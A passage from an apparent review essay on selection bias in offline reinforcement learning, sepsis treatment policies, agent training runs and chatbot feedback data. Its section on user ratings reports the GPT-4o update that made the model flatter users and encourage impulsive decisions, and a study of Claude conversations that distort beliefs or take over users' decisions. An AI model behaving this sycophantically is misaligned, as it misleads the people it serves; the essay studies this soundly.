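| Worse lever | 900 | 10% | 90 |

A system that copies only the winning pulls will use the two levers equally often. The researchers found this both for such systems and for return conditioning, at every value of p they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

At p = 0.1, this system wins 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the original records and 90% for someone who always pulls the better lever. The result agrees with Russo's theorem that success conditioning can't lower the success rate, but the method can still fall far short of the best policy. The winning pulls are also misleading evidence of preferences. The original players chose the worse lever nine times as often as the better one, but they look indifferent if only their winning pulls are counted, because those are split evenly between the two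 levers.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose labeling each run with a learned summary of what happened later instead of with its return. They train the summary to carry no information about chance events, which are rewards and changes in the situation that nobody could have predicted from the past and the current action. The system then estimates the average return for many summaries and acts on the one with the highest estimate. In the lever test, this method came close to the best possible result at every value of p.

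Another experiment used FrozenLake, a game in which the player tries to cross ice but often slips sideways. The training data were 100 runs from a fairly good player, with some of its moves replaced by random ones. When 30% of the moves were random, the new method and the Decision Transformer, a well-known system based on return conditioning, performed similarly. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than a system that copied every run, good or bad, while the new method still played reasonably well.

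Another approach is to judge each action by how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. *ACT* (2023) used this approach in the game 2048, where the aim was to make a 128 tile, and reached a success rate of 100%, higher than that of Paster and colleagues' method. The Decision Transformer and a system that copied the best 10% of runs both settled on poorer strategies that had occasionally worked in the data.

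However, discarding bad runs sometimes works better than return conditioning. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, removed low-scoring runs and trained a simple network to copy the rest. On robot-arm and simulated walking tasks with infrequent rewards, the network matched or outperformed the Decision Transformer. Luck matters little in the usual walking tasks, which are deterministic unless researchers add noise. That fits the view in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that return conditioning finds the best policy only if the environment is almost deterministic or the developer requests a suitable return.

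The remedies for luck all require data that includes the unlucky runs. To prove that their method works, Yang and colleagues assume that rewards and changes of situation are as frequent in the data as in reality, and a log of only successes violates that assumption. In the lever example, such a log would contain 90 pulls of each lever and no losses, so nobody could tell from it which lever was better.

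### AI agents' own runs

Developers who train AI agents on other agents' runs can keep the failed runs, which gives them an advantage over people who collect human records. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one model's runs to train others to carry out tasks on websites. A larger model, GPT-5.1, attempted each task up to five times and received notes on what had gone wrong before each retry. The researchers kept only successful runs of 3 to 30 steps, removed the notes and trained smaller models on what remained.

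The kept runs may thus show a model using its notes to avoid a trap, without including the notes. The skill of the drivers who took the shortcut was missing from the data in the same way. The missing notes did no obvious harm here. Agents trained on these runs needed up to 19.7% fewer steps than agents trained on runs collected without notes. But that comparison covers only tasks that the agents solved, so it is also filtered by success.

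Filtering for success removes some, but not all, examples of recovery from errors. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work by typing commands, counts recovery among seven skills such agents need and describes recorded runs as a way to learn it. If an agent makes one mistake, corrects it and finishes the task, a success filter keeps the run. If it makes several mistakes, one uncorrected error can remove the whole run, including any good recoveries earlier in it. If an agent corrects each mistake 70% of the time, the filter keeps 70% of the runs with one mistake but only 34% of those with three. Every mistake in the kept runs therefore appears correctable. A limit of 30 steps may remove more examples, since a long recovery makes a run longer.

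Liu and colleagues later returned to the discarded runs. They compared a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and looked for the last point at which the two were in similar situations but took different actions. Using about 4,500 examples found this way, they trained the agents further on the action from the successful run. Together with a new training method, the examples raised success rates on three benchmarks by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.2 to 7.7 for the larger one, compared with models trained only on successes. It is unclear from these results how much of the gain came from the failed runs and how much from the new method.

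In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) design tasks by examining how an agent works through them. An independent agent attempts a draft of each task, and a reviewer checks whether it had to explore, diagnose problems and verify its work. If the draft already does some of this for the agent, the system revises it. The researchers collected two runs for each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs. A model trained on the kept runs improved on its starting version by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such tasks. That figure measures the value of the whole dataset, so it is only weak evidence about the filter's effect.

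Because the filter kept 93% of the runs, it cannot have made any type of behaviour more than about 8% more common. It could still have removed a rare behaviour completely if that behaviour occurred only in the 218 discarded runs.

### How strong are the filters in real logs?

In the lever experiment, the researchers set p themselves and could vary it while keeping everything else the same. Freedman and colleagues likewise decided which routes the simulated person would consider. With such designs, researchers can show that a filter causes an error, but not how large the error is in real data, because they also choose the filter's strength.

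A real filter can affect some moments much more than others. Crashes made up only 0.9% of the events in the 100-Car Study, so deleting them all would hardly change what seems to follow an average dangerous moment. The effect could be much larger half a second before a likely impact. If 90 of every 100 such moments end in a crash, the filter removes those 90 and leaves only the ten that end safely.

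Researchers could measure this directly by taking a complete log, deleting known shares of its crashes, training the same model on each version and comparing the predictions. The existing collections are poorly suited to this. The 100-Car Study recorded both crashes and close calls, but its 82 crashes are very few for training a video model. MM-AU has thousands of crashes, but a collection of accident videos can't show how many similar moments ended safely.

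## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Hospital records include deaths as well as recoveries, so they lack the crudest filter in the driving data. Researchers use them to look for better treatments through offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from existing records without experimenting on patients. Selection still enters at several points, mostly when researchers turn a patient's stay into training data.

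The best-known example concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain, and the doses doctors choose vary widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors.

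### How a hospital stay becomes training data

The researchers started with 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They divided the records of each admission, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to up to 48 hours after it, into four-hour blocks. They described each block by 48 variables, such as age and heart rate, and sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, which served as the states. An action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses given during a block, with five levels of each. The reward at the end of the record was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise. The researchers calculated the best action in each state from how often each action led from one state to another, considering only treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

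To count as having sepsis, a patient needed signs of organ failure, a prescription for antibiotics and a sample sent for culture. The sample could follow the antibiotics by up to 24 hours, or the antibiotics could follow the sample by up to 72. The researchers dated the onset to whichever came first, so the time between the two was immortal, as were the hours before onset, meaning that patients had to survive them to be included. This requirement applied to every patient, so it doesn't favour any treatment in itself. But if a dose killed some patients during those hours, their records would be missing and the dose would look safer than it was.

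Deaths within a block can cause a more direct error. The highest fluid level was more than 530 ml in four hours. If 100 patients each receive 200 ml an hour and ten die halfway through a block, the 90 survivors will have received 800 ml, which is in the highest level, and the ten who died will have received 400 ml, which is one level lower. The lower dose looks deadly, although all 100 patients were on the same treatment. In the Boston data this could affect only a minority of deaths, because 7.4% of patients died in intensive care and 18.9% died within 90 days.

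The researchers also removed patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to keep them alive. They counted a patient as withdrawn if the patient had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule filters on outcome, because a patient who had the same treatment and lived would stay in the data. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 20 patients who are dying and 80 who seem to be recovering. Within a day, the 20 die, and so do four of the 80 because their drugs were stopped too soon. The rule removes all 24 patients who died, so the remaining data don't show that stopping too soon can kill.

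The second database, used for testing, recorded only deaths in hospital, so a patient who moved elsewhere and died there would count as a survivor. In Boston, where 11.3% of patients died in hospital, the same definition would have missed about 40% of the deaths within 90 days.

Finally, some measurements are missing. The researchers dropped 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in the second database, mainly because those units had too few records of fluids and vasopressors. To fill gaps in the Boston records, they carried earlier values forward for a limited time and estimated the rest from similar patients. Such estimates can mislead because staff tend to measure sicker patients more often.

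### The claimed benefit

To estimate how patients would have fared under the AI Clinician, the researchers used a form of the weighting described earlier for the streaming service. For each patient, they divided the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment in each block by the doctors' probability of it, then multiplied these ratios together to get the patient's weight. They used these weights to average the rewards. On 79,073 admissions from the second database, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician.

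The second figure, 84.5, is suspiciously high. The formula reduces a reward by 1% for each block before it arrives, so a patient who survives a full record of 18 blocks scores 100 × 0.99^17, or 84.3. Survivors with shorter records score higher, up to 100. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that at most 8% of patients would die, and almost none if most records were full length, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital.

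The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the recommended doses. The system learnt from 13,666 admissions, and the researchers used the remaining admissions to choose and test the model. Wighton incorrectly wrote in Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had learnt from about 100,000 patients.

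### Criticism of the AI Clinician

The most damaging criticism is based on a result in the original paper. In most of the researchers' 500 models, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors did. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) traces this to selection in the evaluation. The method gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and about two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors.

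Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and four of them die. The other 20 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and ten of them die. Under the doctors' treatment, 14% of the patients die. A policy of never giving drugs matches the records of only the 80 mild cases, so its estimated death rate is 4/80, or 5%. Recording how ill each patient was doesn't correct this estimate, because the data contain no severely ill patients who went without drugs.

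Jeter and colleagues also object to the selection of the second database. The first round of exclusions removed 49% of its patients for missing data, and only 2.3% reached the final analysis. The 2.3% figure overstates the loss, since many intensive-care patients don't have sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues report that they included 73.6% of eligible sepsis patients.

They object that the comparison of doses may be confounded. Patients who received 800 ml more fluid than the AI Clinician recommended may have been sicker to begin with, which would explain their higher death rate even if the fluid did no harm.

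Other criticisms concern the reward and the representation of time. The reward depends only on survival, not on restoring a patient's blood pressure, which is the immediate purpose of vasopressors. The records also average blood pressure over four-hour blocks. If a patient's pressure falls, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers within one block, the average may look normal, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure.

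Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 Boston patients, using one-hour blocks. It scored better than the doctors, yet in one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was dangerously low. This case is weaker evidence than their other points because it involves one patient and a different system. They also included only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, which excluded anyone who died before receiving both.

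### When random doses win

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the problem more systematically in *Position*, running over 17,000 evaluation experiments on the Boston data. They compared four reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, CQL, BCQ and IQL) with simple alternatives. The table gives results for a reward based on a standard early-warning score, where higher (less negative) values are better. The second method combines weighting with a model that predicts rewards, so its figures are on a different scale.

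| Policy | Weighting alone | Weighting plus model |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitating doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random doses beat three of the four algorithms by both methods. Giving everyone the maximum dose came second by one method and second-last by the other. A policy that alternated between treatments also scored exactly −4.58 by weighting alone, although its doses were very different from giving no drugs. That could happen if a few patients carried nearly all the weight.

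These results discredit the evaluation methods more than the algorithms, because random dosing is clearly not good medicine. The reassessment also has its own selection effect, since Luo and colleagues removed patients with gaps in their records.

### How quickly comparable patients run out

Comparable patients become scarcer with every decision. With 25 possible treatments per block, there are 625 possible sequences after two blocks and 390,625 after four, far more than the 17,083 admissions. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, measured the consequences in the same sepsis data. If the weights correctly account for doctors' choices, the weighted groups of patients who received different treatment sequences should be similar in characteristics such as age and blood pressure, a property statisticians call covariate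 balance.

In the test data, weighting improved the balance for only the first two blocks when all 25 treatments were considered. With fluids alone, which leaves five options per block, it improved the balance for the first four. Both limits correspond to 625 possible sequences (25² and 5⁴), which suggests that the number of patients per sequence matters more than elapsed time. Even where weighting helped, the balance with all 25 treatments fell short of the usual standard.

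Capping extreme weights did not really help, although it seemed to at every block. Once every patient's weight reaches the cap, all patients count equally and the comparison is the same as without weights. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies are at high risk of bias or the usual checks don't work over so many steps. Even good balance would not have proved the studies right, because it is necessary for a valid causal conclusion but not sufficient.

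### Fixed time blocks in a simulator

Hospital records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different dose, but a simulator can. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used a gridworld with lava and a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators have approved. An expert program generated the data by making decisions at irregular intervals, as doctors do. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions resampled to fixed intervals, then tested the resulting policies in the simulators.

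In the gridworld, only policies trained on the original timing outperformed the expert, and those trained on fixed blocks of time did worst. In the diabetes simulator, two-hour blocks gave worse results than the original timing, and four-hour blocks were worse still. Averaging can also reverse the apparent order of events. In one simulated record, a rise in insulin that followed a meal appeared to come before it.

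The usual evaluation, fitted Q-evaluation, didn't reveal the damage. It trains a model to predict a policy's long-run reward, and here it used the same distorted records as the policy training. It predicted that policies trained on blocks would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the original decisions, but they only matched those decisions or did worse.

The policies trained on the original timing also used a method that accounts for irregular intervals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging. The factor of 1.5 to 3 also cannot be applied to the AI Clinician, because its developers used a different evaluation method. The error resembles immortal time, though, because in both cases researchers treat something that happened later as if it were already true at the start of a period.

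### An improvement that disappeared

Some apparent benefits disappear when researchers change the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals who had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The treatments were six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without statins. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee tried five families of algorithm and 14 reward designs, though not every combination. In a first comparison that used the same reward for every family, none clearly beat the doctors.

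With some other rewards, one algorithm seemed to do better than the doctors. Rhee suspected that these rewards mostly reflected how ill patients had been at the start, so he trained a model to predict each patient's disability score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A patient expected to score 4 who ended at 3 now counted as a success. One reward had an extra penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours, and he adjusted that in the same way.

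| Reward based on | Estimated gain over doctors | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0025 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | −0.0004 |

One point of disability equals 0.167 on this scale, so even the largest estimate was less than a tenth of a point. None of the gains was statistically significant after adjustment, although the second result had a p-value of 0.0002 before adjustment.

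In principle, subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's condition at admission should not change the comparison, because both policies are scored on the same patients and lose the same amount. The estimates shrank anyway, which suggests that they depended on errors in modelling severity, or on chance. The adjusted three-month reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-full recovery, which may have contributed. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have hidden at most 27% of a real benefit. The hidden share may be larger, because the description of the data suggests that the prediction also used disability at discharge, which treatment could already have affected.

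The choice of evaluation method mattered even more. Estimates taken directly from the learning algorithm were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Weighting was unusable because, even with only two decisions per patient, it reduced the 44,894 patients to an effective sample of about 94.

### Patients who drop out

Research on learned treatment policies rarely discusses immortal time by name. It gives little more attention to informative dropout, in which patients' chance of dropping out of the data depends on how they fare. Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover on each of two drugs. If a clinic loses track of half the patients who didn't recover on the second drug, its records for that drug will show 80 recoveries among 90 patients, or 89%.

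Rhee excluded about 4,900 patients because their three-month outcome was missing. Their strokes had been more severe, averaging 6.8 on a standard scale, compared with 4.0 for the others. Wang and colleagues' proof implies that an analyst can correct for this if severity at admission fully explains whose outcomes are missing, but perhaps not if some patients missed the follow-up because they were too disabled to attend.

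The missing patients would have to gain about 0.08 each, equivalent to half a point on the disability scale, to raise the average gain among all 49,800 from +0.0025 to +0.0101. That is about 30 times the estimated gain among the other patients, so dropout alone probably does not explain why the benefit disappeared.

Immortal time bias may also affect Rhee's results. Rhee defined the treatments from prescriptions at discharge, but 744 of the patients died in hospital. If Rhee counted all of them as receiving no drugs, they would make up 29% of the no-drug group, and the drugs would look protective for the same reason as in the corticosteroid cohorts.

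### The case for learned policies

The AI Clinician's developers took several precautions. They limited the system to treatments that doctors commonly used, chose among models by a cautious lower bound on estimated performance, and tested the chosen model on patients from other hospitals. They also called for prospective trials. After other researchers had reviewed the work, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) described it in more detail. Learning treatment policies from hospital records is also reasonable in principle, because when doctors treat similar patients differently, their records contain information about the alternatives.

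Testing on other hospitals' data shows whether a system has learnt only the habits of one hospital, but it can't reveal a bias that both databases share. When Suissa applied the faulty Ontario method to patients in Saskatchewan, the false benefit appeared again. Jeter and colleagues also point out a difference between the two sepsis databases. Giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston database, but with no increase in the second.

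A stronger defence would be to design the analysis to imitate a specific randomised trial, which would force researchers to define time zero. Spear and colleagues know of no reinforcement learning study that has done this for sepsis or for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. Frost and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow new patients, are scarce in this field.

### When no one knows the right dose

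Records are most informative about policies close to current practice, but these policies also offer the least room to improve on it. In the stroke registry, over 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. The AI Clinician would have departed much further from practice, giving vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, so the records contain fewer comparable patients for testing it.

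Researchers can use records to expose a faulty evaluation without knowing the right treatment. If random doses or no drugs score higher than the doctors' decisions, the evaluation method is faulty, and a learned policy's high score on the same test is little evidence that the policy is good. Researchers can also check a model's short-term predictions, such as a patient's blood pressure an hour after a given dose, against what happened to patients who received that dose.

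Records can also help researchers decide what to test in a trial. Rhee's learned policy and the doctors chose the same treatment at discharge for 71% of patients, and 57% of all their disagreements were about whether to add a statin. Researchers can't settle that question from the registry, because about 90% of the patients received statins and few of the others were comparable to them. A trial could randomise the patients on whom the policy and the doctors disagree.

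## User ratings and annotator comparisons

A company that runs a chatbot can keep every conversation, but unlike a hospital, it usually learns how a conversation turned out only if the user volunteers an opinion. People and records drop out at several points before these opinions, or paid annotators' comparisons, reach a reward model.

### Where ratings get lost

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, give unusually full figures for a coding assistant used inside Google. They sampled 372 developers, who had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 exchanges over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 exchanges (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

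Some people stopped using the assistant before they could rate anything else. The researchers used a language model to judge the mood of developers' messages, and its judgements matched human ones in 75% of the cases they checked. Developers who used the assistant in one four-week period but not in the next had been more negative, on average, than those who came back. The correlation was weak (0.15), so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. The sample excluded people who had made ten or fewer requests, so it missed anyone who tried the assistant a few times and gave up.

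Satisfied users are also easy to miss. About 7% of the exchanges contained a negative message and 1% a positive one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because people often end the conversation once they have what they want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found the same imbalance in WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of chatbot conversations. About a third of the Google conversations had only one request. Some of those developers presumably got their answer and others gave up, but the messages alone don't show which.

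Some algorithms can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers had nearly the same content. Some interfaces allow a tie, and others offer an even number of options to prevent one. A developer who needs a winner and a loser has to drop the ties or split them. If 100 people compare two answers and 60 call it a tie, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B, dropping the ties gives A 75% of the votes, while splitting them evenly gives it 60%.

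### When delighted users rate more often

Suppose a developer tries two styles of answer on 1,000 users each. Style A delights 30% of its users and mildly disappoints the rest. Style B mildly pleases 70% and mildly disappoints the other 30%. Delighted users leave a rating 10% of the time, and everyone else does so 1% of the time.

| | Users | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A, delighted | 300 | 10% | 30 up |
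| Style A, mildly disappointed | 700 | 1% | 7 down |
| Style B, mildly pleased | 700 | 1% | 7 up |
| Style B, mildly disappointed | 300 | 1% | 3 down |

Style A gets 81% approval (30 of 37) and style B gets 70% (7 of 10), although B satisfies more than twice as many people. The general rule is

odds of a thumbs-up = odds that a user is satisfied × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users).

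The last factor is 10 for style A and 1 for style B. If the developer uses the logarithm of these odds as a reward, A scores 0.61 higher than B. With ratings from everyone, A would score 1.69 lower. The error is ln 10, or 2.30, and collecting more ratings in the same way would not reduce it. In this example, A scores higher than B whenever delighted users are more than about 5.4 times as likely to rate as the others.

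The ratings give each delighted user ten times the weight of a mildly pleased one simply because delighted users click more. One could still reasonably prefer A on the grounds that delight is worth more than mild pleasure. If mild pleasure counts as 1 and mild disappointment as −1, A is better for the average user as long as delight is worth more than about 3.7, but the ratings don't measure how much delight is worth.

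### Correcting for people who don't rate

The bias has the opposite effect if annoyed users rate most often. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive but the estimated share of good answers was 83%. By the rule above, dissatisfied users would have had to rate nine or ten times as often as satisfied ones. The 83% is itself a corrected estimate, so it is weak evidence of how large the bias was.

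They then ran a simulation in which they knew the true share of good answers. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10 and counted those scoring 7 or more as good, which was 62% of them. They simulated users who rated some topics more often than others and who, depending on the topic, were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Inverse probability weighting, which here weighted each rating by one over the share of conversations on its topic that received a rating, raised the estimate only to 38%. It corrected for differences in rating rates between topics, but dissatisfied users were still overrepresented within each topic.

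This is hard to fix because the same rating counts can come from very different levels of satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. That could happen if 40% of users were satisfied and everybody rated 5% of the time. It could also happen if 80% were satisfied, with satisfied users rating 2.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 15%.

Morandi and Viswanathan's best method avoids this problem by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. It gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The example above suggests that operators can't get these two figures from their own feedback data, because the counts don't include the satisfied users who gave no rating, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that any operator can.

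The simulation also favoured the method. Simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, so the assumed 7% was exactly in the middle. At Google, where users rated 0.6% of exchanges, 7% would probably have been far too high. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points and the uncorrected average by 2.5. The method did much better than the average when the two groups' rating rates were far apart.

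### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that user feedback probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

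This account does not attribute the problem to selection. The users who rated may have liked flattery more than those who didn't, or most people may enjoy agreement when they first read it, in which case ratings from everybody would have had the same effect. In trials before release, OpenAI looks at ratings and also at usage data, which include people who never rate. The trial users seemed to like the new model, which suggests that unrepresentative raters were not the whole problem. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI doesn't report the different measures separately.

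Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results. To address the problem, OpenAI planned to add an optional early testing phase for users who want to give feedback and, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both changes seem sensible, but they introduce their own selection effects. Volunteers for early testing are unlikely to be typical users, and a company can most easily measure long-term satisfaction among people who still use its product.

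### Ratings given too early

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

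Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret. But many people who regret following advice never return to say so. A thumbs-up therefore often measures how the advice felt at the time, and the later result is missing from the data.

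Potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations during 2025. Sharma and colleagues point out that this share could have grown without any change in how often such conversations occurred. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 600 concern simple failures, such as broken code, and 40 concern a personal crisis. If a better model reduces the failures to 200 and nothing else changes, the crises rise from 4% of rated conversations to nearly 7%. The researchers could not separate this explanation from others, such as users becoming more willing to confide in the assistant.

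A reward model won't necessarily favour the same answers as the raters. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used an ordinary reward model to pick the best ones. This selection did not much change the share of harmful answers. The reward model did not show the clear preference for harmful answers that the thumbs ratings had suggested, but it did not screen them out either.

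### Comparing new users with those who stayed

Usage reports sometimes compare long-standing users with new ones. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* on learning curves (2026) covers conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points when the analysts compared people doing the same tasks, and 4 points when they also controlled for model, type of use and country.

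Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but it acknowledges survivorship bias, because the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using it. This resembles immortal time bias, since someone has to stay for six months to count as a six-month user.

Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, and nobody improves. Within six months, 100 people from the more successful half and 300 from the other half leave. The 600 who remain succeed 63% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a new group of 1,000. Comparing people within the same task or country doesn't solve this, because the people who left are missing from every task and country.

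This explanation is plausible because the developers in the Google study who stopped using the assistant had been somewhat less happy with it. Learning may still explain part of the gap. A better test would follow people from signup and compare the early and later conversations of each user who stayed.

The difference also affects estimates of what people use an assistant for. Personal matters accounted for 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. Data dominated by long-standing users would therefore understate the share of new users' conversations that are personal.

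### When the person who asks also rates

Even if everybody rated every answer, users would still be rating answers to questions they had chosen themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that this makes a user's aim a confounder:

question asked ← user's aim → rating

In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model with no information about who is asking may learn that people with medical questions want jargon. It will then give high scores to answers that a worried patient can't understand.

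They set out conditions under which recorded preferences can be used to predict what people would prefer in other cases. Two are the most demanding. The comparisons people see must be unrelated to their preferences, after the analyst accounts for known facts about those people, and every kind of person must have some chance of seeing every kind of comparison.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and the two parts contain different kinds of prompts. Other researchers had added artificial labels comparing each pair by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the standard to apply, and varied how often it matched the type of prompt. When it always matched during training, all three designs they tried scored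 below 55% on mismatched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data improved all three.

For these models, the researchers knew each annotator's aim, which developers seldom do. The researchers' preferred remedy is to assign comparisons at random across a representative group of people, though this doesn't account for those who skip the comparison. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices. Lambert mentions a similar question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the roles might reduce sycophancy, but it would make long conversations harder to collect, and a stranger may not know what the writer wanted.

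### What unanimity does to a preference

Developers can also discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer asks three randomly chosen annotators and keeps the result only if all three agree. All three choose A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The developer keeps 37% of the results, and 93% of those favour A.

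Keeping only comparisons on which three annotators agree raises the inferred difference in reward from ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to ln(0.343/0.027), or 2.54, exactly three times the original. Requiring five annotators to agree would make it five times the original. Taking the majority vote of three and keeping every comparison would give A 78% of the results and make the difference about 1.5 times the original.

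The filter never reverses a preference, so a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is more popular loses little. But tripling every difference in reward has the same effect as cutting the usual penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour to a third. The model will therefore move further towards what the majority likes, although 30% of people prefer the opposite.

### Evidence for discarding close comparisons

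The best argument for filtering is that many close comparisons are mostly noise. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score both answers in each pair. They had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original human choice 83% of the time in the fifth of the pairs with the largest score differences, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

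More human judgements could separate noise from real disagreement, but the researchers calculate that most of the contested pairs would need 28 to 97 judgements each, depending on the confidence required. They instead kept the pairs with the largest differences and trained new reward models on them. They used these reward models to train three language models, then had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with those that human annotators had preferred.

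| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, largest differences | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filtered data did better in every case. The figures for both random and filtered subsets are the best of several sizes, which biases comparisons with the full data in their favor. Comparing the two kinds of subset with each other is fairer, and the filtered subsets led by 6 to 9 points. Results generally got worse when the researchers discarded more than about half of the pairs, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

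Their other main measure, "calibrated accuracy", is less convincing. It is the average probability that a reward model assigns to the human's choice. It rose with filtering, while the share of pairs the model got right stayed about the same. Greater confidence alone can produce this pattern. If a model is right on 70% of pairs and always assigns its own choice a 70% probability, it scores 58%. If it is right equally often but assigns its own choice a 93% probability, as it might after training on unanimous votes, it scores 67%.

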